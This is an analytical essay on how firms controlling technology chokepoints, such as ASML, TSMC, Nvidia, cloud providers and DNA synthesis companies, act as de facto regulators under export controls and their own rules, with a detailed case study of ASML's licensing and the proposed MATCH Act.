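# Private firms that hold technology chokepoints acting as de facto regulators

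## Technology chokepoints and the firms that hold them

A technology chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that users cannot bypass and that one or a few suppliers control. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several of them. One Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips that other firms design. One American company leads in designing AI processors, and a handful of cloud companies rent out much of the computing power. In biotechnology, the companies that make DNA to order hold a looser chokepoint.

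A company that controls a technology chokepoint can turn a customer away, and the customer may have nowhere else to go. This gives the company's sales decisions some of the weight of public rules. These firms differ considerably in how much they decide for themselves. ASML, which makes lithography machines, mainly carries out governments' licensing decisions. The chip manufacturer TSMC and cloud providers are legally required to assess their customers. The chip designer Nvidia writes rules for its own buyers, and DNA synthesis companies screen orders under a code they agreed among themselves.

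### What makes a chokepoint last

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan's essay on ASML and Dutch bargaining power, uses three criteria for a chokepoint: the product has few substitutes, newcomers face high barriers to entry, and engineers cannot easily invent a way around it. A large market share alone is not enough, because a firm that sells nine-tenths of some product may have little hold on its buyers if a rival could start making the same thing next month.

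ASML's most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, meet all the criteria for a chokepoint. Estimates of their development cost run to tens of billions of dollars, and ASML's position also depended on access to American patents. In the late 1990s an American research consortium, which Intel had set up after Congress cut public funding for EUV, merged with ASML's consortium and gave the company a licence. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML then bought the leading American lithography company, which left it as the only lithography firm with access to the American patents. Canon has since invested for years in an alternative that stamps circuits onto silicon, but nobody has yet made stamps that are durable enough.

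A supplier's hold is even firmer when the customer needs its help after the sale. ASML sends engineers to work alongside its machines, and some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, require skill that people learn only by doing them. A buyer who lost that support might not be able to keep a very expensive machine running. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would use this dependence by barring firms from servicing advanced machines at Chinese chipmakers as well as from selling them.

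Rented computing power leaves the customer even more dependent, because the provider can close an account at any time. A customer who buys a chip outright can run it for years on its own premises, resell it or ship it abroad. Diversion, in which a lawfully sold product is moved to an unauthorised user or place, is therefore a much bigger worry for chips than for lithography machines, which are few and hard to hide. ASML says remote telemetry lets it account for every EUV machine it has installed.

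### From the lithography machine to the data centre

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins divide the supply chain for AI computing into companies that design chips, those that fabricate and package them, those that install them to provide computing power, and those that use this power to build or run AI systems. The fabricators in turn depend on toolmakers such as ASML.

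A chip starts as part of a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects light onto the wafer via a mask that carries the circuit pattern. The light hardens or softens the coating, a wash removes the soft parts, and a corrosive chemical etches the silicon underneath. The factory then strips off the remaining coating and repeats the cycle for each layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and compete only with Nikon's. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, produced by firing a laser at droplets of tin to heat them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. ASML was still the only maker of EUV machines in July 2026, according to Casteels, and Dylan puts its output at around 70 a year. ASML faces a chokepoint too, because only the German firm Zeiss makes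 the mirrors for these machines.

ASML's largest customer is TSMC, a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts TSMC's nearest rivals, Samsung and the Chinese foundry SMIC, at 5.9 and 5.4 per cent for the same quarter. These shares cover chips of every generation, so they probably understate TSMC's hold on the newest ones.

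Nvidia designs AI processors but owns no chip factory, so it has TSMC make them and sells them to the companies that fill data centres. In June, Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training models to inference, the everyday running of finished models. China, where US rules limit what Nvidia may sell, gives some idea of how fast buyers can switch. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026, when Nvidia had 34 per cent of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips and its rival Huawei had 28 per cent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese suppliers together had passed half of their home market, while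 Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models. After nearly four years of restrictions, Chinese buyers had gone far in replacing Nvidia's chips for ordinary work, but much less far for the most demanding work.

The finished processors go into data centres, many of which belong to public cloud providers, private companies called "public" because any customer can rent from them. Through remote access, a developer in one country can use chips in another over a network without possessing them. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. The figures cover all kinds of cloud computing, not just AI chips. Newer companies are also growing fast, including CoreWeave, a neocloud (a firm that mainly rents out AI chips), which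 had 2 per cent. No single provider can shut a customer out of this market, so a restriction on rented computing works only if it binds nearly all of them.

### From the laboratory to the DNA company

A laboratory that needs a particular gene usually orders it from a synthesis company. A researcher sends the company the sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical bases of DNA. If the company accepts the order, its machines build short strands one base at a time. Staff then join the strands into the full-length piece, check it and post it to the laboratory. The laboratory can then put the DNA into cells, which use it as instructions for making a protein or, in the case that worries biosecurity experts, part of a virus.

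A DNA company has the complete sequence before it makes anything, so it can examine the product as well as the buyer, whereas Nvidia cannot tell from an order what its processors will compute. But dozens of companies sell synthetic DNA, and a laboratory can also buy a benchtop machine and make short pieces itself, so by Dylan's criteria DNA synthesis barely counts as a chokepoint. It acts like one only when most suppliers refuse the same orders.

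### Export controls

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main kinds of export control.

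Some controls apply to specific sensitive products, which BIS lists on its Commerce Control List with a classification number and technical description for each. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product's classification and destination. Firms have an incentive to design products just below the technical limits. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers slightly slower versions, which BIS considered nearly as good for training AI models. A year later BIS widened the rule to cover them.

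Other controls depend on the customer. The Entity List names companies, institutions and people, Huawei among them, to whom exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. Controls can also depend on the use, so that an otherwise unrestricted part needs a licence if a Chinese factory will use it to make advanced chips. BIS also requires American citizens and companies to get a licence before they help such a factory, even if the help involves no controlled product.

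Sellers cannot be sure what their customers intend, so US export law uses a knowledge standard, under which a seller is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, of a forbidden use or user. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials may infer that awareness when a seller has deliberately avoided the facts. Much of the judgement therefore falls to the exporter, which classifies the product, looks up the customer and weighs any warning signs before applying for a licence or shipping without one.

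American law also covers goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for a foreign-made item if the item, or the equipment that made it, is the direct product of US technology or software. A Taiwanese factory that uses American tools may therefore need a US licence to send a chip to a Chinese buyer. The rule applies only to the products, destinations and customers that BIS specifies. The December 2024 version covered foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin integrated circuit. It also treated chips made with American machines as US-origin, which CSIS reads as including effectively every chip in the world.

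America's allies have nothing like it. They can restrict exports on their own authority, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. But adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international list for goods with military uses, requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years.

### How states use the hubs

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) proposed "weaponized interdependence" as an explanation of how one state comes to have such reach. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate power, whereas earlier scholars, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected global trade and communications to spread it by making countries depend on each other. Newcomers connect to whoever already has many connections, because a service is often more useful when others use it and because central firms learn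 more than those at the edge. In time a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and leaving makes sense for a user only if many others leave too.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from the bank that later became Citibank. They wanted cheaper and safer messages and did not intend to create a tool of foreign policy. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

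A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions at home. The United States and its European allies together could monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it. The United States could gather information from the internet through American companies but lacked the domestic institutions to have another country cut off. With only two cases, Farrell and Newman reasonably present them as a test of whether their argument is plausible.

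The geography of AI computing fits their point about jurisdiction. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud providers in October 2023 and found nine cloud regions (clusters of data centres) that offered Nvidia's best chip at the time, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The survey counted regions, not chips, and left out Google's own processors.

SWIFT and ASML became chokepoints for largely different reasons. SWIFT became more useful to each bank as other banks joined, whereas ASML's position rests mostly on cost, patents and accumulated skill. Hosting a chokepoint firm also doesn't guarantee control over it. Casteels argues that ASML gives Europe little power of its own, because the light source in its machines comes from San Diego and the US foreign direct product rule lets Washington claim jurisdiction over machines that rely on American technology.

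In Farrell and Newman's account, states coerce, and companies are mostly their instruments. But no state ordered SWIFT to reject the French postal company La Poste, which had applied to join for its banking business. SWIFT rejected it because it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT had a monopoly, and SWIFT agreed to change its membership rules. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, a definition that can include companies.

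### Why control of supply appeals to people who fear dangerous technology

Some people favour chokepoints as protection from technology that could kill on a vast scale, rather than as a way to gain an advantage over a rival state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. A future discovery, perhaps in biology, might have no such obstacle, and then it would be too dangerous even if only one person in a million wanted to use it for destruction.

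As a general remedy for this danger, Bostrom considers surveillance close enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. In one version, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software passes suspicious scenes to human officers. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Bostrom leaves open whether the world is so vulnerable, and sets aside the objections to such a system as already familiar.

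Checks on suppliers look mild by comparison. If a dangerous project needs something that only a few companies sell, those companies can stop it without anyone having to watch the rest of the population. Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, and that people no longer be free to buy their own machines. Governments would in effect be tightening a chokepoint that the market had left loose.

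Bostrom considers this a partial remedy. It works only while the crucial ingredient is scarce, unlike the glass and batteries in the thought experiment. It can still gain time, because a new technology may need specialised equipment for some years before ordinary people can use it. But it concentrates power in the suppliers and whoever directs them. It may also become less effective with use, since each refusal gives a buyer a reason to find or build another source.

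## When a supplier counts as a regulator

A de facto regulator sets, applies or enforces access rules for others without being an official regulator. A company that controls a chokepoint does not become one just by refusing a customer, since businesses often turn customers away for ordinary reasons, such as a small order or late payment.

### What regulators do

The Pacific Institute's *Literature Review* (2013), a review of voluntary rules, defines regulation as controlling economic and social activities by "making, implementing, monitoring, and enforcing rules". For a supplier, this involves four functions. It makes rules about who may have its product or how they may use it. It decides which customers qualify. It monitors them after the sale, for instance by checking where a machine is or how much computing power an account uses. It punishes those who break the rules, usually by ending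 supplies, repairs or access.

A company can be a de facto regulator without performing every function of a regulator. Many take their rules from a government and only decide which customers satisfy them. But the company has to hold particular customers to a general rule, whoever wrote it.

A rule binds more strongly when whoever sets it controls a chokepoint. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) gives the example of the New York Stock Exchange, which traders formed partly to keep out unreliable and unscrupulous brokers. The exchange did some of a regulator's work, setting rules and excluding people, long before it had a chokepoint. In the early 1900s it handled only a fraction of the trades even in New York, because most deals took place in brokers' offices, in coffee houses and on the street. A broker whom the exchange rejected could carry on trading, and federal law did not require every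 broker to register until 1983.

### Monopolists, contractors and choosy sellers

A dominant supplier acts as a regulator when it makes access depend on who its customers are or how they behave. An app store that removes apps for misusing personal data is regulating in this sense. Taking a large commission is only a use of market power, because a monopolist can overcharge customers regardless of who they are or what they do with the product. People sometimes use the term more broadly, for any dominant company. A witness before the Canadian Parliament, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, described very large firms as "de facto private regulators" because they impose contract terms and tolls on a market, such as the high commissions in Apple's and Google's app stores.

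The supplier's motive makes no difference to this test. A supplier might forbid resale to protect its prices or to keep its product away from a hostile army, and the customer has to obey either way.

A government contractor may do regulatory work too, but its authority comes from the contract. If a ministry hires a software company to process licence applications, the ministry sets the task, pays for it and can give the work to another company when the contract ends. No ministry hired TSMC to supply the world's chip designers. Its power over them comes from its factories, and a government that wants to use this power has to order, persuade or pay the company to cooperate.

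### Making companies police their customers

Legal scholars have long asked when the law should hold one private party responsible for stopping another's wrongdoing. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examined "gatekeeper liability", which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant who had no part in a fraud can stop it by refusing to certify false accounts.

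Kraakman recommends holding gatekeepers liable only under certain conditions. The misconduct must be serious, and penalties for the wrongdoers must not be enough to deter it. The gatekeepers must not already have enough reason to prevent it, and they must be able to prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoers would rather deal with someone else. The law must also be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

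Suppliers at a chokepoint meet some of these conditions unusually well. An American court cannot easily punish a foreign buyer who smuggles chips to a banned user, and a fine would do little to deter someone who wants to start an epidemic. A seller also loses money on each refusal, so it may refuse too few customers unless the law requires it to refuse more. The chokepoint matters most for reliability. A chipmaker that cannot buy EUV machines from ASML has no other supplier, whereas a company whose auditor refuses to approve its accounts may try another. Detection is much easier for DNA companies, which can read each order, than for chip sellers, which would have to track their products for years.

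*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) sets a stricter test. Gatekeeper liability adds to the penalties wrongdoers already face, so it makes sense only if the two together deter wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternative. Tuch thinks this is very hard to show.

*A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) raises another objection, that traditional theory concentrates on the possible misconduct of the people who must pass the gate and pays little attention to their rights. The paper is about search engines and internet providers, but the objection also applies to chips and DNA, because many of those who must pass the checks are honest businesses and researchers.

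Kraakman's typical gatekeepers are accountants, lawyers and other advisers who provide a supporting service. Van Loo found that American agencies had more recently begun to enlist companies at the centre of the economy. He calls these companies enforcer-firms. For example, the oil company BP must audit the operators of offshore platforms for environmental compliance, and American Express must monitor independent debt collectors for deceptive practices. The agency typically makes the company write a right of inspection into its contracts and act against any violations it finds.

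Facebook has been both a target and an enforcer of private regulation. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, ordered it to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse the certificate, and Facebook could respond by hiring another auditor. Facebook also has to police the companies that make apps for its platform, but it can cut them off entirely, which may ruin them.

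Van Loo's enforcer-firms are usually customers or crucial partners of the businesses they police. A chokepoint firm instead sells to the businesses it polices. Like an auditor, it loses income when it turns one away, which gives it a financial reason not to enforce a rule. But it has the power to enforce one because, like an enforcer-firm, it is very hard to replace.

### Companies between governments and customers

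*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) treats regulation as a relationship among three parties. A regulator makes a rule, a target has to follow it, and an intermediary helps put it into effect. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a limited number of inspectors for imported food, so it also relies on private auditors.

Regulators turn to intermediaries mainly for what they lack themselves, such as staff in the right places, technical expertise, independence, or the trust of the people a rule affects. A chokepoint firm can offer the staff and the expertise. ASML's engineers, for instance, work inside factories that a foreign official could hardly enter, and they understand what they see there. But such a firm is hardly independent of the companies a rule targets if it wants to sell to them.

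Intermediaries also shape the rules they apply. They have to interpret general wording in particular cases, and Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal expect regulators to leave them more of this work when a rule is broad or ambiguous. They can also report on how a rule is working, which gives them a say in its revision.

The regulator in this model can be a private body. The ANNALS (2017), which published the model, presents it as covering all forms of regulation, including those without a state. A supplier can therefore be an intermediary when it applies an export control and a regulator when it sets its own conditions. A distributor that passes those conditions on to the final buyer may then be the intermediary.

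*Rethinking Private Authority* (Green 2014) distinguishes two ways private rule-makers get their authority. Their authority is delegated when a state hands them a task, and entrepreneurial when they make rules on their own initiative and others adopt them. *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* (Green 2010) studies an entrepreneurial case, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Two non-governmental organisations created these rules for measuring companies' emissions, and firms chose to use them although no state had given the organisations authority to impose them. A chokepoint firm has less need to persuade others to adopt its rules, because customers who need its product may accept a rule they dislike.

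Governments can also get companies to make rules without formally delegating anything. The Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill in the US Congress that would have given owners of intellectual property more power over the internet, failed after millions of people joined an online protest against it in January 2012. Tusikov's *Chokepoints* describes how a small group of companies still took on a similar role with the tacit backing of the US and other governments. One chapter, *Internet Firms as Global Regulators*, covers non-binding agreements against the sale of counterfeit goods. Officials from the United States, Britain and the European Commission played a central role in pressing internet companies to sign them. Enforcement then shifted from removing individual advertisements to disabling whole websites. The companies had no explicit state mandate but did not act purely on their own initiative,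 so they fall somewhere between Green's two categories.

### Companies with aims of their own

Farrell and Newman conceded in 2021 that their original theory had left companies no real independence from states. Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues (2025), in *Digital corporate autonomy*, argue that large technology companies decide for themselves when to go along with governments and when to resist. They attribute this freedom in part to the companies' control of infrastructure and to governments' growing use of informal arrangements, which leave companies more room to bargain than formal treaties would.

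A company caught between rival states can push back against political interference in its business, adapt its operations to serve both sides, or openly side with its own government, perhaps even calling for tougher measures against foreign competitors. Broeders and colleagues take these options from earlier work by Choer Moraes and Wigell.

For example, Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, after Russia's invasion in 2022. According to Broeders and colleagues, SpaceX restricted the service at least three times. In September and October 2022, Ukrainian troops trying to retake occupied territory found that Starlink did not work beyond the front lines. Around the same time, Musk refused to enable it along the Crimean coast, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. In February 2023, SpaceX limited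 Starlink's use for offensive purposes, particularly drone strikes.

SpaceX made these rules itself and enforced them by technical means, and Ukraine had no comparable alternative. Its position also gave the company leverage over the US government. An American defence official recalled that the Pentagon "started to get a little panicked" because Musk could turn Starlink off at any moment. Under this pressure, the government agreed to pay $145 million for the Ukrainian military's use of the service, although Musk appeared to withdraw the request after the story leaked and drew a backlash.

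Broeders and colleagues chose the digital industry because they expected corporate independence to be especially visible there. Their cases are good evidence that companies can act independently, but don't show how often companies in other industries do.

### A scale of four positions

Chokepoint firms differ in how much of the regulating they do themselves. At one end of the scale, a government writes the rule and decides whether to approve individual sales. At the other end, companies write the rule together and apply it to their own customers.

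| Position | Who makes the rule | What the firm decides | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a state's decision | A government, which also grants or refuses licences | Whether a sale needs a licence, and whether to apply for one | ASML |
| Screening duty | A government, in general terms | Whether a particular customer or order is acceptable | TSMC and cloud providers |
| Supplier's own rule | The firm | What to demand of customers, who qualifies and what happens to those who disobey | Nvidia |
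| Industry code | Competing firms together | The common rule, jointly with the others, and whether each of its own orders passes | DNA synthesis companies |

A company that applies a state's decision still has to interpret the rules, and it can lobby for different ones, but it cannot lawfully make a sale if the government refuses a licence. A duty to screen customers leaves more to the company's judgement, since two careful companies may reach different conclusions about the same customer. When a supplier sets its own rule, it can also change the rule or waive it for a favoured buyer.

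Industry codes sit at the far end even though a member of a code has less freedom than a company with its own rule, since it cannot rewrite the code without the others. Together, the members decide more than a single company does because they set the standard for most of a market, and a customer who tries another supplier meets the same standard.

One company can occupy several positions on the scale at once, so it is more accurate to place each rule separately. Broeders and colleagues recount that after the invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft stopped many parts of its Russian business in line with government sanctions, but also suspended all new sales in the country, which went beyond what the law required. Intel and AMD stopped supplying consumer chips as well as those with military uses. Undisclosed pressure can make even a single rule difficult to place, since outsiders may not know whether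 a company acted voluntarily.

### Hard cases

A garden shop owner who refuses to sell fertiliser to a man who asks odd questions about explosives is just a seller declining a sale. The owner has judged one customer, but he has not applied a general rule, will not monitor the man afterwards and cannot punish him. The man can also drive to the next shop, so there is no chokepoint. If a law obliged every shop to refuse suspicious buyers, the owner would have a screening duty and perform one of the four functions, deciding who qualifies. His shop would still be easy to replace, but the law would have created something like a chokepoint by binding all of its competitors.

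A card network that drops a merchant comes much closer to regulation. MacCarthy (2010), in *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability*, describes a "steady march" by regulators towards controlling the internet through intermediaries. Payment companies are well suited to this role because few online shops can survive without them. Tusikov's chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* examines how Visa, MasterCard and PayPal police websites that sell counterfeit goods. Under non-binding agreements, they cut off the sites' income by withdrawing their services.

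The law bans counterfeits, but payment companies police websites for them, decide which sites have broken the rule and punish those sites. No law requires them to do this. Payment companies sometimes make the rule as well, for instance when they turn away sex workers whose work is legal.

The chokepoint is incomplete because a merchant may be able to take bank transfers, and losing one card network matters less if the other stays. Much of the payment firms' power comes from acting together, since a site that loses Visa, MasterCard and PayPal will struggle to find a replacement that its customers use. In this respect the agreements resemble an industry code, although governments played a large part in creating them.

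In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic made the access rule and chose who qualified. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can also monitor what users do with it and close their accounts, so it can perform all four functions. Anthropic's restriction falls on the scale as a supplier's own rule.

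Whether Anthropic also held a chokepoint depends on how far ahead its model was. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Organisations outside the programme therefore probably had no equal substitute for exploiting flaws at first. But a lead of some months is far weaker than ASML's hold on EUV machines, because Anthropic's rule could keep the capability scarce only until another developer matched the model and sold its own more freely.

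Anthropic soon widened access. On 9 June, it released a model of the same class to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Most customers no longer needed to be on a list, but Anthropic still decided which uses of the model to allow.

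## ASML: carrying out licence decisions made by states

ASML probably has the firmest control of any firm that holds a technology chokepoint, but governments decide whether it may send its advanced lithography machines to China. The company's own choices are mostly about matters related to the sale, such as repairs, spare parts and what information it passes on.

### What EUV and DUV machines can make

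Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. A rival would therefore need a new light source and new optics, on top of the patents and practical skill that ASML built up over decades. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), AEI, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says one machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts.

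Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use ordinary lenses, with a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML ships about 90 per cent of these machines. DUV machines cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, but a chipmaker can divide a pattern into coarser parts and print them one after another, a method called multi-patterning. A modern 7-nanometre chip (the number names a chip generation, and newer generations have smaller numbers) takes more than 80 lithography steps. On a DUV machine, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. AEI estimates that making chips this way takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV.

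Each extra exposure also has to line up with the previous ones, and mistakes ruin chips. By 2022, the Chinese foundry SMIC was nevertheless selling 7-nanometre chips made without EUV machines. Its 5-nanometre process may cost 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and as few as a fifth of the chips may be usable. An ordinary company would probably not accept such high costs and low yields, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have accepted them. The EUV ban has therefore made advanced chips expensive and scarce in China, but not unobtainable.

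It is harder to say how scarce they will stay. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines in 2024, and AEI estimates that about 90 went to China, enough to process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. The wafer figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines run every hour of the year and all work on advanced chips. AEI also estimates that China's output is only 1 to 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's.

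### Who grants the licence

When a Chinese factory orders a machine, ASML checks whether the model is on a control list. If it is on the Dutch list, ASML applies for an export licence from the Central Import and Export Office, a branch of Dutch customs. Sensitive applications go to the Dutch foreign ministry, which decides them case by case.

The European Union has little part in licence decisions. It cannot itself order controls on chipmaking equipment, but Article 9 of its export regulation lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands relied on that article for its 2023 rules, according to CSIS.

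Those rules cover less than the American ones. The Dutch government can add a machine to its export control list, but it has no equivalent of the US Entity List of restricted buyers. It also does not restrict services to advanced chip factories unless those services involve weapons of mass destruction. In February 2023, the former US export control official Kevin Wolf told a Senate committee that Dutch and Japanese firms would still be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

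American law applies to ASML mainly because its machines contain US technology and it employs Americans. The US government can also ask the Dutch government to refuse a licence, or ask ASML not to ship, without invoking any law.

### From the first refusal to the 2024 rules

The first important refusal came from such a request. EUV machines already needed a Dutch licence when a Chinese customer ordered one. Casteels recounts that the Dutch government withdrew the licence in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, describes heavy American pressure and a sale blocked at the last minute. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

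As Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, the United States sought to restrict those too. It limited its own exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington and reportedly reached an informal agreement, but they never published the details. The Dutch government announced new export controls in March, and they took effect in September.

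Chinese buyers bought more equipment during the interval. A *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The Dutch rules applied to the NXT:2000i, a DUV immersion machine, and later models. ASML still had licences to deliver some of these until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024, it announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two models, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that ASML had cancelled some shipments at the request of American officials, weeks before the ban was due to take full effect. If so, American officials approached the company directly, although the Dutch government made the legal decision.

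By then, the United States had also gone further than the Netherlands. In October 2023, it began to require American licences for sales of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even though Dutch law allowed these sales. It based the requirement on the machines' American content.

The American requirement did not apply if the exporting country controlled the same machine itself. In September 2024, the Netherlands adopted the restriction the Americans wanted by adding both models to its own list. This returned the decision to the Dutch government, and ASML began applying to The Hague for licences instead.

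### The MATCH Act

The United States widened its control over foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024 but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would make such an exemption depend on how closely allies follow American policy. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), allies would have 150 days to match US limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. Casteels notes that a single American component or piece of software would bring a machine under these controls, so they would cover nearly everything ASML builds.

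Supporters see DUV machines as the gap in existing controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

The MATCH Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed for more than half a century and would almost certainly pass again. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach the act and two other export bills, and that his was the last approval needed. Negotiators had also replaced the original ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first. American officials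 would therefore still decide whether a Dutch company could repair machines it had already sold.

The Dutch foreign ministry called measures of this kind "unacceptable between partners". *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that prime minister Rob Jetten described the bill as "extremely unwise" and that the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected. The outlet has reason to play up quarrels between Washington and its allies, but Western reports describe the Dutch position the same way.

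### What ASML still decides

DUV machines require specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this on site in China. AEI argues that restrictions on new sales will achieve little while ASML keeps several hundred existing machines running. It therefore wants governments to stop the servicing of any machine that can make advanced chips, whoever owns it.

Stopping service would probably hurt Chinese chipmakers before it hurt ASML. IO+ gives the usual estimate of ASML's service income from China as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, only a few per cent of its total sales. But critics of the bill warn that Chinese engineers might respond by taking the machines apart, modifying them and copying them. The threat to stop service is therefore strong, but it may lose its force once a government carries it out. Stopping service would also remove ASML's engineers from Chinese factories,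 where they can see what is being made.

ASML also decides what to design, and a small technical difference can determine whether a machine needs a licence. One measure regulators use is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up one exposure with another. The NXT:1980i fell just outside the Dutch limit of 2023, so ASML could keep selling it without a Dutch licence for another year. ASML had launched that line years earlier, whereas Nvidia designed its slower chips for China after the American rules appeared. Still, a company that knows the limit can choose which models to keep producing and which upgrades to offer. AEI would set limits by what a machine can do, including its overlay and the size of its lens opening, so that regulators would not have to rely on what a buyer says it will make.

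Governments also depend on ASML for information. In the summer of 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied this, citing remote data from its machines. That data is good evidence, but ASML collects it and has an interest in what it shows. An outside inspector would have to check the machines in person to settle the matter.

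During a shortage, ASML must also choose which customers wait. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had already planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, and perhaps by as much again in 2028, before customers raised their forecasts further. Who gets the next machine may matter a great deal to competing chipmakers, but allocating machines by price or order date is ordinary business. Allocation would become regulation only if ASML prioritised customers by who they were or what they planned to make.

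ASML can argue in public against rules it dislikes, and it has a lot of money at stake. Its sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. China's share was nearly a third in 2025, and ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent in 2026. Most of this expected drop comes from growth elsewhere. ASML had revenue of more than €32 billion in 2025 and forecasts €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, according to *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Sales to China would therefore fall from roughly €10 billion to roughly €9 billion.

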